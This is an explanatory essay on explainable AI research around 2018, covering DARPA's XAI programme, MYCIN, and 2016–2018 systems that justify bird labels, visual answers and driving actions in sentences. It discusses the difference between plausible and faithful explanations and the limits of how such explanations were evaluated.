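# Explainable AI research in 2018: explaining neural network decisions to users, and the limits of the explanations

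## What explainable AI meant in 2018 and who wanted it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make automated decisions understandable to the people who act on them or are affected by them. Around 2018 most of this research dealt with neural networks, the programs behind that decade's advances in recognising images and translating text. A network could label a photograph correctly and attach a probability to the label, but not even the engineers who built it could read off why it had chosen that label. Researchers responded by building systems that gave a reason with the decision, in the form of a sentence, a highlighted region of the image, or a list of the inputs that mattered most.

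*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) names medicine, criminal justice and financial markets as areas where people's inability to understand models had begun to seem a problem. New European data protection rules had also prompted discussion of a right to explanation. Lipton argues that people ask for an interpretation when the score a model maximises in training leaves out something they care about. He cites a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The data supported this because doctors treated asthma patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive. Examining what the model had learned could reveal this danger, but measuring its accuracy on past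 patients did not.

### What a neural network computes

A network turns numbers into other numbers. A photograph enters as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs until the last layer produces one number for each possible label. A final step converts those numbers into probabilities. Training sets the weights. An algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label on many examples and each time shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

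Nobody chooses a neural network's individual weights or assigns them meanings. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress briefing on a US military research programme, gives the usual rough picture, in which units in the first layer respond to simple shapes, units further on to more complex structures, and units in the last layers to abstract concepts. That may be right in general, but it is little help to someone who wants to understand one decision. Each answer draws on a huge number of weights, and the effect of any one of them depends on the rest. Knowing that a certain connection in the fourth layer has the weight 0.37, for example, does not explain why the network called an animal a cat.

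Lipton offers two tests that make the complaint more precise. The first is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation up to the prediction in reasonable time. The second is whether each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as a branch of a decision tree does when it sorts out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A large network fails both tests, but Lipton is equally critical of models that are often called simple. A very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a small network. The weights of a linear model can also mislead, because the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weakened immune system. It is therefore safer to use "black box" for a particular model whose workings a person cannot follow than for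 a whole family of algorithms. A model may be a black box because it is too complex or because its owner refuses to disclose how it works.

### Programs that could print their reasoning

Older AI programs had much less of this trouble. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, stored its medical knowledge as rules supplied by experts. Rule 9 was roughly this: if the organism is Gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, of strength 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program turned such rules into explanations. Its builders composed every rule from a library of 60 basic elements and gave each element an English template with blanks, so that MYCIN could translate any rule into English. During a consultation, the program also recorded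 in a tree each goal it pursued, each rule it tried for that goal, and whether the rule succeeded.

MYCIN could then explain a step largely by looking it up. In one consultation from the chapter, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is working on. The organism is known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen; if the infection also began outside the hospital, the organism probably belongs to the enterobacteria. A second WHY moves up a level, to the rule that uses this category to identify the organism. HOW moves down, from a fact on the screen to the rule that established it or to something the doctor entered earlier. When the doctor asks how it knew the Gram stain, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

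The strength of this kind of explanation is that it shows the rule the program used. But as Clancey later explained in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, MYCIN's rules condensed models of disease that the program did not contain. A doctor could therefore see which rule had led to a conclusion, but not why the rule was medically sound.

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, says that earlier AI systems failed because they cost too much to build and broke down too easily in the real world, not because their explanations were poor. Machine learning did better because it constructs its own internal representations from data, but this meant losing the readable trace of the earlier systems' steps. A neural network can also print a record of its steps, but that record would consist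 of millions of multiplications and contain none of the words a doctor uses to talk about a patient.

### DARPA's programme

That call, issued on 10 August 2016, began a large organised effort to recover explanations without returning to hand-written rules. The next day the programme's manager, David Gunning, briefed prospective bidders. In his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), he expected eight to twelve developer teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose eleven, which would total about $9 million to $22 million a year at those rates. Work began in May 2017.

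*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how the agency divided the work. Eleven developer teams, led from universities such as Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon and companies such as Raytheon BBN, each had to build an explainable model and an interface to present the explanations. Five teams worked on data analytics (classifying events in video, images and text), three on autonomy (the decisions of simulated vehicles, robots and game players), and three on both. A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

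The plan covered four years. The teams demonstrated their first systems and presented pilot studies in May 2018, according to DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The first formal evaluations followed in the autumn. Each team chose its own test problem for this round, which made it hard to compare approaches. In the second phase planned in the 2016 call, all teams would face common problems set by the evaluator, but by 2019 Gunning and Aha were describing problems that the developers and the evaluator selected together.

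DARPA wanted explanations for end users who depend on a system's output but did not build it, rather than for machine-learning engineers. Its standard examples were an intelligence analyst deciding whether a big-data system's recommendation deserves further investigation, and an operator deciding whether to send an autonomous vehicle on the next mission. Gunning's slides list six questions that such a user should be able to answer: why the system made this choice, why it did not make a different one, when it works well, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how the user can correct a mistake.

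Only the first two questions are plainly about a single decision. The others concern how the system behaves in general, and a good reason for one decision may not answer them. In Gunning's own illustration, today's system labels a picture "cat" with a probability of 0.93, and tomorrow's adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws and displays a telling detail of the image. That explains why the system chose the label, but an analyst still wouldn't know which cats it will miss. DARPA wanted users' trust to be "appropriate", so a successful explanation would sometimes lead the user to overrule the machine. The agency planned to judge the systems by experiments with users.

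The call sketched three strategies. One, which DARPA called deep explanation, was to change deep learning or add to it so that it yields more explainable features or generates explanations. One suggestion was to use photo-captioning methods to train a second network to write explanations for the first. Gunning's 2017 briefing gives an example of such an explanation: the bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white and has a red spot on its crown.

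A different approach was to train an interpretable model from the start, one with more structure than an ordinary neural network. DARPA's example was the Bayesian rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules that an algorithm learns from data. Its inventors had used it to predict strokes. The rules look a little like MYCIN's, but experts didn't have to write them.

Model induction explains an existing model without changing it. A program varies the model's inputs, records the outputs and infers from them an approximate model that a person can understand, called a surrogate model. DARPA cited a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that works on almost any model because it needs no access to the model's internals. Under the same heading, DARPA also invited bidders to use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

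It is surprising to ask for a rationalization, which here means a justification generated from the decision and the input alone, with no link to the process that produced the decision. The caption-writing proposal came close to this, since DARPA noted that the second network would not explicitly identify the features the first had used. An analyst who reads the resulting sentence cannot tell whether it describes the system or only the picture.

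### Plausible and faithful explanations

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method or network component that runs after the decision and plays no part in making it. An inherently interpretable model has a restricted form that lets a person follow how it reaches its prediction. DARPA's strategies fit this division only in part. Rule lists are inherently interpretable and model induction is always post-hoc, but deep explanation includes both kinds. The Berkeley team trained additional networks to explain existing ones and also built networks out of explicit modules whose structure a person can inspect.

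Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Writers in 2018 had no settled terms for this distinction and used "fidelity", "transparency" and "accountability", sometimes interchangeably. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) clearly distinguished faithfulness from plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses both terms and treats checking faithfulness as an open problem.

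Suppose the network in the woodpecker example has learned to recognise tree bark, because nearly every woodpecker in its training photographs was clinging to a trunk. A second network, trained on sentences written by birdwatchers, generates the explanation that the bird has a red spot on its crown. This is true, and any birdwatcher would accept it as a reason. Yet the first network still labels the image "woodpecker" if someone paints over the spot, and stops doing so if someone replaces the bark with a lawn. The explanation is plausible, and correct about the bird, but unfaithful to how the first network made its decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that a model can reach the right conclusion by a different route from the one a correct explanation describes.

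Whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning hardly matters when the model is identifying birds. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a case where it does matter, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not whether it is faithful to how the system reached its answer. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with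 how the system reached its answers. This is a problem for a programme like DARPA's, which set out to measure explanations by their effect on users. Such experiments can show that an explanation is useful, which is enough for many purposes, but not that it is faithful.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions underneath the tests:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain both alike.
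- A model that decides similarly on similar inputs reasons similarly about them, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently, so erasing the supposedly important parts should change the decision.

None of these assumptions is reliable. If every woodpecker in a set of test photographs sits on a trunk, a network that detects bark and a network that detects red crowns will agree on every picture. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumptions. They expect any explanation simpler than the model to fail somewhere, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task and inputs than simply whether it is faithful.

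They also make no exception for models whose makers call them inherently interpretable. Many researchers had put models that use attention in that class. In attention, a network assigns weights, summing to one, to parts of its input before combining them, and the weights seem to show which parts mattered most to the output. Work published in 2019 cast doubt on that interpretation.

Two disputes grew out of this. The first is whether the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable. DARPA's call assumed that they do, and Gunning drew the relation as a graph with an explainability axis marked "notional". If he was right, a hospital or an army that insists on a readable model must accept more wrong predictions. The second dispute is whether an explanation produced for a decision reflects what the model computed. This matters less where a readable model predicts as well as a black box,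 because there is then little reason to rely on a doubtful explanation of the black box. Otherwise, the user may have nothing else to go on.

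## Networks that justify an answer about an image in words and by pointing

In August 2016, DARPA suggested that captioning methods could train one network to write explanations for another. *Generating Visual Explanations*, by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, had already described a system of this kind in March 2016. The system names the species of a bird in a photograph and gives a reason in a sentence. The woodpecker explanation in Gunning's briefing, which mentions the red spot on the crown, matches one of the system's outputs almost word for word.

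Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations from justifications. An introspective explanation describes how the network arrived at its output, for instance that it labeled a bird a western grebe because filter 2 had a high activation. A justification names something in the picture that supports the label, such as the bird's red eyes. They built a system that produces justifications, which they thought were more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

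A justification also had to be true of the particular photograph and mention something that sets the species apart. A caption about a large bird in the water with a white neck and a black back describes a western grebe well enough, but it also fits a Laysan albatross.

### A bird classifier with a sentence generator

The photographs came from a standard collection of 11,788 images of 200 North American bird species. Other researchers had already gathered five sentences describing the bird in each image in detail, but the writers were not trying to explain why the bird belonged to its species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore had to train their network to produce explanations using only descriptions as example text.

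The system first runs an ordinary classifier, which names the right species 84% of the time. The sentence generator then receives the 8,192 numbers that the classifier's second-to-last layer computed for the photograph, and a code for the predicted species. It writes one word at a time, computing a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the picture, the predicted species and the words so far, and drawing the next word at random according to those probabilities.

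Training the generator combines two goals. The first is the usual one for captions, which is to make the words of the human description more probable. This does nothing in particular to favour distinctive features, so Hendricks and colleagues added a reward for wording that is specific to the species. The generator writes a sentence w, and a separate sentence classifier, which receives only the words, estimates which species they describe. The reward is

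R(w) = p(C | w),

the probability that the sentence classifier assigns to the correct species C. Drawing a word is an all-or-nothing choice, so training can't trace a small change in the reward back through it to the weights. The researchers borrowed a method from reinforcement learning that gets around this by making each sampled sentence more probable in proportion to its reward.

The sentence classifier recognised the species from unseen human descriptions only 22% of the time, partly because many descriptions, such as one of a white bird with grey wings, fit several species. The reward still helped. The full system scored 56.7 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human sentences and gives extra credit for rare phrases, while a generator that received only the photograph scored 42.0.

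Two experienced bird watchers then ranked the sentences of five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, where random ranking would give 3. That was only slightly better than the 2.92 of the second-best version, which never received the photograph and gave the same sentence for every bird of a species.

The predicted label strongly influenced the sentences. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the generator a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species, it described colours the bird did not have. The image also had some influence, since the same false label on a Baltimore oriole produced red and yellow, which are close to the oriole's real yellow-orange. The reward probably made the problem worse, because the sentence classifier has no access to the photograph, so a typical feature of the species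 earns the same reward whether or not this bird shows it.

In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers whether the features mentioned in the generated sentences were visible in 2,000 test photographs. About three quarters of the phrases were correct, but only about half of the sentences had no errors.

Their remedy was a network called a phrase critic. The generator writes 100 candidate sentences for a photograph, and a program picks out phrases such as "red beak". Another network finds the region that best matches each phrase. The critic, trained on pairs of true sentences and copies with an altered feature, scores how well the phrases fit, and the system keeps the fluent sentence with the highest score. This raised the share of error-free sentences to about 60%. In one of the remaining failures, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit,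 and the system described the beak as red.

The critic can also be used to partly answer one of DARPA's questions, why the system did not choose something else. It takes the features typical of a similar species, finds the one that fits the photograph worst, and negates it. For example, a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill.

These checks compare the sentence with the photograph, not with what the classifier relied on. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018, describing their aim as generating rationalizations rather than introspective explanations.

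### From a question to an answer

Several of the same researchers then added pointing in *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). Its Pointing and Justification model, or PJ-X, answers a question about a photograph or names the activity in it, writes a sentence to justify the answer, and highlights the evidence. The paper's leading example is the question "Is this a healthy meal?" about a photograph of a hot dog.

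An existing image network, ResNet-152, turns the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, with 2,048 numbers describing the content of each cell. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, turns the question into another list of numbers. PJ-X adjusts the question's list and each cell's list to the same length, then multiplies them together. Two small layers reduce the products to a single score per cell. The scores for the same photograph therefore change with the question.

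A function called softmax turns the 196 scores into an attention map. If s(n,m) is the score of the cell in row n and column m, the weight of that cell is

α(n,m) = exp(s(n,m)) / Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)),

where the sums run over all rows i and columns j. The exponential makes every weight positive and the division makes them sum to one. If there were only four cells, with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first would get a weight of about 0.71 and the others just under 0.10 each.

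PJ-X now multiplies each cell's 2,048 numbers by the cell's weight and adds the results across cells. This produces one list of 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph, dominated by the cells with large weights. The model combines this list with the question again, and the last layer chooses among the 3,000 answers that were most common in the training data. For the hot dog, it chooses "no".

When the weights are laid over the photograph as a heat map, they show how much each cell contributed to the weighted sum, which the answer depends on. The map doesn't show what the last layers did with that sum. A map concentrated on the hot dog could accompany either a "yes" or a "no", and it can't show whether the sausage, the bun or the toppings mattered. Earlier layers also mix information from neighbouring parts of the photograph into each cell.

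### From the answer to a sentence

PJ-X begins its explanation only after it has an answer. It converts "no" into a list of 300 numbers, adjusts lengths again, and combines the result with the grid that already contains the question. Two more small layers score the 196 cells again, and the same softmax formula turns the scores into a second attention map. PJ-X shows the user this second map as its pointing.

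With the new weights, the model computes another weighted sum of the original image features and multiplies it by the codes for the question and the answer. A decoder, which is a recurrent network, uses the result to write the sentence word by word. In the hot dog example, the sentence mentions the hot dog and its toppings, and the second map highlights the hot dog. For a photograph of another meal, the model answers "yes", because "it contains a variety of vegetables on the table", and points to the vegetables but not to the bread.

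When the model runs, its answer shapes the second map and the sentence, but neither can change the answer. For question answering, Park and colleagues first trained the answering half on a much larger set of questions. They then either froze its weights or adjusted them further while the explaining half learned from human sentences. With frozen weights, the system would give the same answers without the explaining half.

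Park and colleagues describe PJ-X as justifying its answer post hoc. An earlier version of the paper, *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), states more explicitly that the model justifies its predictions without fully explaining the network's inner workings. It opens with the observation that people are good at explaining their decisions, although their explanations do not always match their initial reasoning.

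During training, the researchers gave PJ-X correct answers and human-written sentences but never showed it where to point, so its second map highlights whatever helps the decoder reproduce those sentences. The map is therefore better evidence of how the model wrote the sentence than of how it chose the answer. The 2016 paper uses it to check whether the decoder draws on the objects it mentions or merely repeats memorised text.

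### Sentences and outlines from people

Unlike the bird system, PJ-X could learn from sentences that people had written as explanations, which Park and colleagues collected in two datasets. The first, VQA-X, builds on an existing collection of questions about everyday photographs. Many of those questions, such as what colour a banana is, leave people little to explain beyond saying that they see the answer, so the researchers favoured questions that earlier annotators had judged too hard for children under nine. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers, because a model that has memorised one reason per question will fail on one photograph of each pair.

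Annotators for VQA-X saw a photograph, a question about it and the answer, and wrote an explanation to follow the word "because". The dataset contains 41,817 of these explanations, each one sentence long, for 32,886 question-answer pairs about 28,180 photographs. Training pairs have one explanation each, while validation and test pairs have three.

The second dataset, ACT-X, has 18,030 stills from YouTube videos of 397 activities, with three sentences per image, or 54,090 in all. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", with the correct activity filled in. They had to use at least ten words and avoid naming the activity. Some of the activities are hard to tell apart. Road biking and mountain biking both involve a bicycle and a helmet, so a good explanation has to mention the road or the mountain path.

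For part of each dataset, other annotators outlined the objects or regions that most strongly justified the answer, producing 6,000 outlines per dataset. An older dataset, VQA-HAT, had recorded which parts of a blurred photograph people uncovered to answer a question. Park and colleagues considered these records a poorer guide to evidence, because someone looking for a restaurant's name may inspect several other buildings first.

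In both datasets, people explained why a correct answer was correct. They had no access to a network, so they could not explain its decisions. PJ-X learned from these explanations what a person would say to defend an answer.

### Scoring the sentences and the maps

Park and colleagues scored the sentences on 1,000 test items from each dataset, all of which PJ-X had answered correctly. For each item, three people compared the generated sentence with a human one, without knowing which was which. At least two of the three judged the generated sentence at least as good for 45.1% of the VQA-X items and 38.2% of the ACT-X items. The 2016 bird system, which Park and colleagues retrained on descriptions of the activity photographs, reached 17.4% on ACT-X.

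The table sets these ratings beside the results of a second experiment, in which people guessed whether the model had answered correctly.

| Version of PJ-X | Sentence at least as good as a human one, VQA-X | Same, ACT-X | Correct guesses about the model, VQA-X | Same, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | – | – | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Trained on descriptions | 34.5% | 22.9% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
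| Without the second attention map | 40.1% | 21.4% | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Full model | 45.1% | 38.2% | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The ratings depend a good deal on which items the judges see. In the 2016 paper, judges rated sentences for 250 randomly chosen photographs per dataset, including any that the model answered wrongly, and the figure for ACT-X was 26.4%. The automatic scores for ACT-X are identical in the two papers, so the sentences were probably the same. Part of the rise to 38.2% may come from leaving out photographs that were difficult for the model.

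The restriction to correct answers also hides the fact that when the model is wrong, its explanation justifies the wrong answer. On ACT-X, the CIDEr score drops from 58.7 when the decoder receives the correct activity to 22.0 when it receives the predicted one. On VQA-X, the score drops only from 73.4 to 71.3.

Two wrong answers from the 2016 paper show how little such a sentence can reveal about the mistake. When asked what a swimming bear was doing, the model answered "eating", because "it is hungry and likes food". Nothing in that reason comes from the photograph, and anyone who had heard only the question and the answer could have supplied it. The model also answered no to "Should we stop?" when the correct answer was yes, and its reason was that the light was green. Park and colleagues suggest that it had mistaken a red light for a green one. It's just as possible that the decoder, given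 the question and the answer "no", produced the usual reason for not stopping, and the sentence would be the same in both cases.

A related worry is that the model copies its explanations from the training data. In the 2016 version, which used a smaller VQA-X, 29.7% of the sentences generated for validation questions were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% on ACT-X. Park and colleagues suspected that this was because each training question had only one sentence. Some short reasons will recur legitimately, but a model that has learned which reasons usually go with which answers can look persuasive on ordinary questions while making little use of the photograph.

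The pointing results are more revealing because PJ-X has two maps, and Park and colleagues compared both with the human outlines. They ranked the grid's 196 cells by weight and by how strongly people had marked them, then correlated the rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. On VQA-X, the second map scored 0.3423 and the map used for answering scored 0.2211. On ACT-X, the second map scored 0.3933, while the answering map showed almost no agreement with the human outlines, at 0.0104.

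Another measure, earth mover's distance, is the effort needed to shift the weight on one map until it matches the other, so lower is better. On ACT-X, the answering map had a distance of 4.78 from the human outlines, worse than the 3.25 for weight spread evenly over the whole photograph. The second map had a distance of 2.54.

On ACT-X the two maps clearly differ, since one matches the human outlines noticeably better than the other. The model uses some parts of the photograph to name the activity and others to write about it. On VQA-X the maps are more alike, with a correlation of 0.4563 in the 2016 version.

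Someone who wants to know what influenced the answer should prefer the answering map, even if it looks odd. A map with no relation to the human evidence might be a useful warning that the model recognises activities by something irrelevant. Park and colleagues noted in 2016 that the answering map can help with understanding and debugging a model, but is not necessarily the best choice for showing evidence that agrees with human justifications. They printed both maps side by side then, but the examples in the 2018 paper show only the more human-looking one.

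All these scores are higher when an explanation resembles a human one, so they measure plausibility. The judges compared the generated sentences with human ones, the automatic measures counted shared words and phrases, and the pointing measures used human outlines. On ACT-X, the map that scored better played no part in the answer.

### Guessing whether the model was right

The guessing experiment appears to test what people learn about the model. Participants saw the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. They guessed whether the model was right, which it was in exactly half of the cases. Explanations raised the share of correct guesses from 57.5% to 70.0% on VQA-X and from 51.5% to 80.5% on ACT-X.

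These gains are large because the participants knew the correct answer and could infer the model's answer from the sentence, which is generated from that answer. In one example from 2016, the photograph shows manual labour but the model's sentence says that the man is sitting on a yoga mat, so anyone can infer that the model did not answer "manual labour". If participants had been shown the model's answer itself, they could have compared it with the correct one and been right every time. The experiment shows that the explanation reveals the model's answer, which a rationalization does just as well as a faithful report.

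On VQA-X, judges preferred the sentences from the version without a second map to those from the version trained on descriptions, but participants guessed better with the version trained on descriptions. That version also showed them a map, which may explain the difference.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) ruled out this shortcut in their study *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* They recruited 280 crowd workers to predict the behaviour of a different question-answering model. Some predicted whether it would answer correctly, and others predicted which answer it would give. The explanations were attention maps, saliency maps, or bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers without naming the answers. None of these made a statistically significant difference.

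Workers who learned the true outcome after each of 50 training examples were about 13 percentage points better at predicting failures than those who did not, and their success at naming the exact answer rose from 21% to 51%. They learned the model's tendencies, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed. The explanations, by contrast, seem to have encouraged people to see patterns in them that were not there. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found this easy to do when they tried the task themselves.

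The experiment included no written justifications, so it does not refute the result for PJ-X. But it makes it more likely that PJ-X's explanations helped because their words suggested a particular answer, rather than because people understood how the model works.

The participants in both studies could see the photograph, but blind users of an image-reading assistant cannot, so a convincing explanation is a greater risk for them. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gave noon as the time a photograph was taken, citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggested a high sun. The correct answer was the afternoon, and the explanation did not include the time shown on the clock.

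He and colleagues scored such explanations in two ways. One score is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms. The other measures how strongly the explanation supports the given answer over the alternatives. Hendricks and colleagues had set similar requirements in 2016, when they wanted an explanation of a bird label to be true of the picture and specific to the label. In a study with 30 participants per condition, people judged answers without seeing the image. Showing them the product of the two scores next to the explanation improved their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points on one dataset. The rate at which they believed wrong answers fell by 15.4 points.

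### Answer first or reason first

The VQA-X dataset stayed in use longer than the model it was made for. In *e-ViL* (2021), Kayser and colleagues compared four explanation systems on three datasets. Their own system, which joined a network for images and text to the language model GPT-2, beat the earlier ones by a large margin. According to *Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations* (2022), VQA-X was one of the three datasets, and people's subjective ratings again decided how good an explanation was. In this field, the ground truth for an explanation is a sentence that a person wrote, so "ground-truth level" in that title is a claim about plausibility, not faithfulness.

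Later work was not always as cautious as the PJ-X papers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) asserts that explanations force models to reveal their internal process, but a model is not forced to do so when the part that generates the explanation runs after the answer and cannot affect it.

Current models that handle both images and text can also write the reason before the answer. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, tested both orders on two such models, with the rest of the instructions unchanged. One task was to decide whether a photograph supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Without further training, the stronger model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, scored 79.2 on contradictions when it wrote the reason first and 52.1 when it answered first,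 on a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. After training on explanations, writing the reason first no longer helped the model on contradictions, where it scored 87.4 that way and 88.4 when it answered first.

Liang and colleagues also count how often a model gives the same answer whether it writes the answer or the reason first, and treat agreement as a sign that explanation and prediction are connected. Results from their other model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, show the weakness of that measure. When it had to choose which of two pictures matched a caption, it nearly always chose the first. In the half of the test where the second picture was correct, it was right 0.8% of the time, and its answers under the two orders agreed in 98.7% of cases. They agreed because the model chose the first picture whatever reason it wrote.

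## Whether a generated sentence reports the cause of the decision

PJ-X generated its justification only after it had an answer. In the same year, several of the same researchers tried to tie the explanation more closely to the decision. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) trained one network to drive from dashcam video and another to explain the driving in sentences such as "because the light is red". The aim was to base the explanations on the parts of the scene that had influenced the driving.

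Kim and colleagues contrast rationalizations with introspective explanations, which are based on the system's internal state and describe what in the input caused the behaviour. They think either kind can make people more willing to ride in a self-driving car, but that a rationalization is less useful to someone who wants to predict what the car will do or tell it to drive differently.

Suppose a car brakes at a junction where the light is red and a van has stopped ahead, and the generated explanation is "Because the light is red." That is a good reason to brake, but if the network responded to the van instead, a passenger who believes the explanation will expect the car to stop at the next red light too, which it may not do.

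### A controller and a sentence generator

The driving network, or controller, learns to imitate human drivers. At each step it takes the latest four frames of a ten-frame-per-second video, shrunk to 90 by 160 pixels. Five layers turn these frames into a grid of 12 by 20 regions, with 64 numbers describing each region. As in PJ-X, an attention map gives each of the 240 regions a weight. A recurrent network then predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from the weighted sum of the regions and from information about the car's current motion and route.

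A region with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum, so Kim and colleagues treat the map as marking everything that could have influenced the driving. To make the map easier to read, they train the controller with a penalty that grows with the map's entropy, −Σᵢ αᵢ log αᵢ, where αᵢ is the weight of region i. Entropy is highest when the weight is spread evenly over the picture and zero when a single region has all of it. The penalty makes the controller concentrate on fewer regions but also makes its driving less accurate. The average error in acceleration was 2.29 m/s² without the penalty, 2.68 with a penalty strength of 100, and 5.02 with a strength of 1,000.

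Kim and colleagues then froze the controller and trained the sentence generator, so training the generator could not change how the car drove. The generator receives a summary of each frame together with the predicted acceleration and change of course. It describes what the car is doing, then gives a reason.

In the version that Kim and colleagues call strongly aligned, the generator has no attention map of its own for the picture. It works from the controller's weighted sums for each frame, so anything the controller's map left out is also missing from the explanation.

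In the weakly aligned version, the generator computes its own map, and training penalises it for departing from the controller's. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another:

D = Σᵢ cᵢ (log cᵢ − log gᵢ),

where cᵢ is the controller's weight for region i and gᵢ is the generator's. If there were only two regions and the controller gave them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a generator with the same weights would incur no penalty. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would cost about 0.19, and the reversed weights, 0.2 and 0.8, about 0.83. The generator therefore has some freedom to look elsewhere, but it pays heavily for neglecting what the controller concentrated on.

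For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained a generator with its own attention map and no such penalty. They call its sentences rationalizations. The generator receives the video and the predicted acceleration and change of course, but its attention has no link to the controller's.

### Explanations from imagined driving instructors

Kim and colleagues collected examples of driving explanations for the generator in a dataset called BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation). It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, each about 40 seconds long, for a total of more than 77 hours. Crowd workers who knew US driving rules watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. For each action, they marked the start and end, then wrote what the driver was doing in one box and why in another. They described more than 26,000 actions.

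Like the annotators for PJ-X, these workers had not seen the network operate, and they had not driven the cars either. Kim and colleagues say that the resulting explanations are rationalizations, and that no one can collect human explanations of what the controller was doing.

The action alone is also a good guide to the reason. Kim and colleagues compared the reasons given for clips in which two workers had described the action in identical words. The two workers' reasons scored 200.72 against each other on CIDEr, the measure of overlap that Hendricks and colleagues used for bird descriptions. A reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 136.72. All three versions of the generator received the controller's predictions, so a version could score fairly well by giving common reasons for the predicted action, such as slowing down.

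The table gives the scores of their explanations on CIDEr-D, a variant of that measure, and the share of them that at least two of three judges rated correct. The judges rated the aligned versions trained with an entropy penalty of 100.

| Version | CIDEr-D without entropy penalty | CIDEr-D with entropy penalty of 100 | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 61.99 | – | 64.0% |
| Strongly aligned | 62.24 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
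| Weakly aligned | 64.19 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that alignment generally improves the explanations. The automatic scores support this, although the gap is small when no version uses a sharper controller map. The human ratings are much weaker evidence for it. The judges saw 250 clips, so the percentages correspond to 165 correct explanations for weak alignment, 160 for the rationalization and 156 for strong alignment. Strong alignment, the version tied most closely to the controller, did worst. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller attends to places where something important might have been, such as a spot where a stop sign could stand, and that this confuses the generator.

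In one of their examples, the controller's map covered a vehicle in front, and the aligned versions generated an explanation that the car ahead was moving slowly. The rationalization's map did not cover that vehicle, and its explanation was that the car was turning right.

### The same regions but not the same reasons

Even perfect alignment of the two maps guarantees only that the controller and the generator draw on the same regions of the picture. Each region comes with 64 numbers, which the two networks can use differently. If a traffic light and a van's brake lights fall in the same region, the controller may respond to the brake lights while the generator, which has learned what people say at junctions, wrongly gives the red traffic light as the cause.

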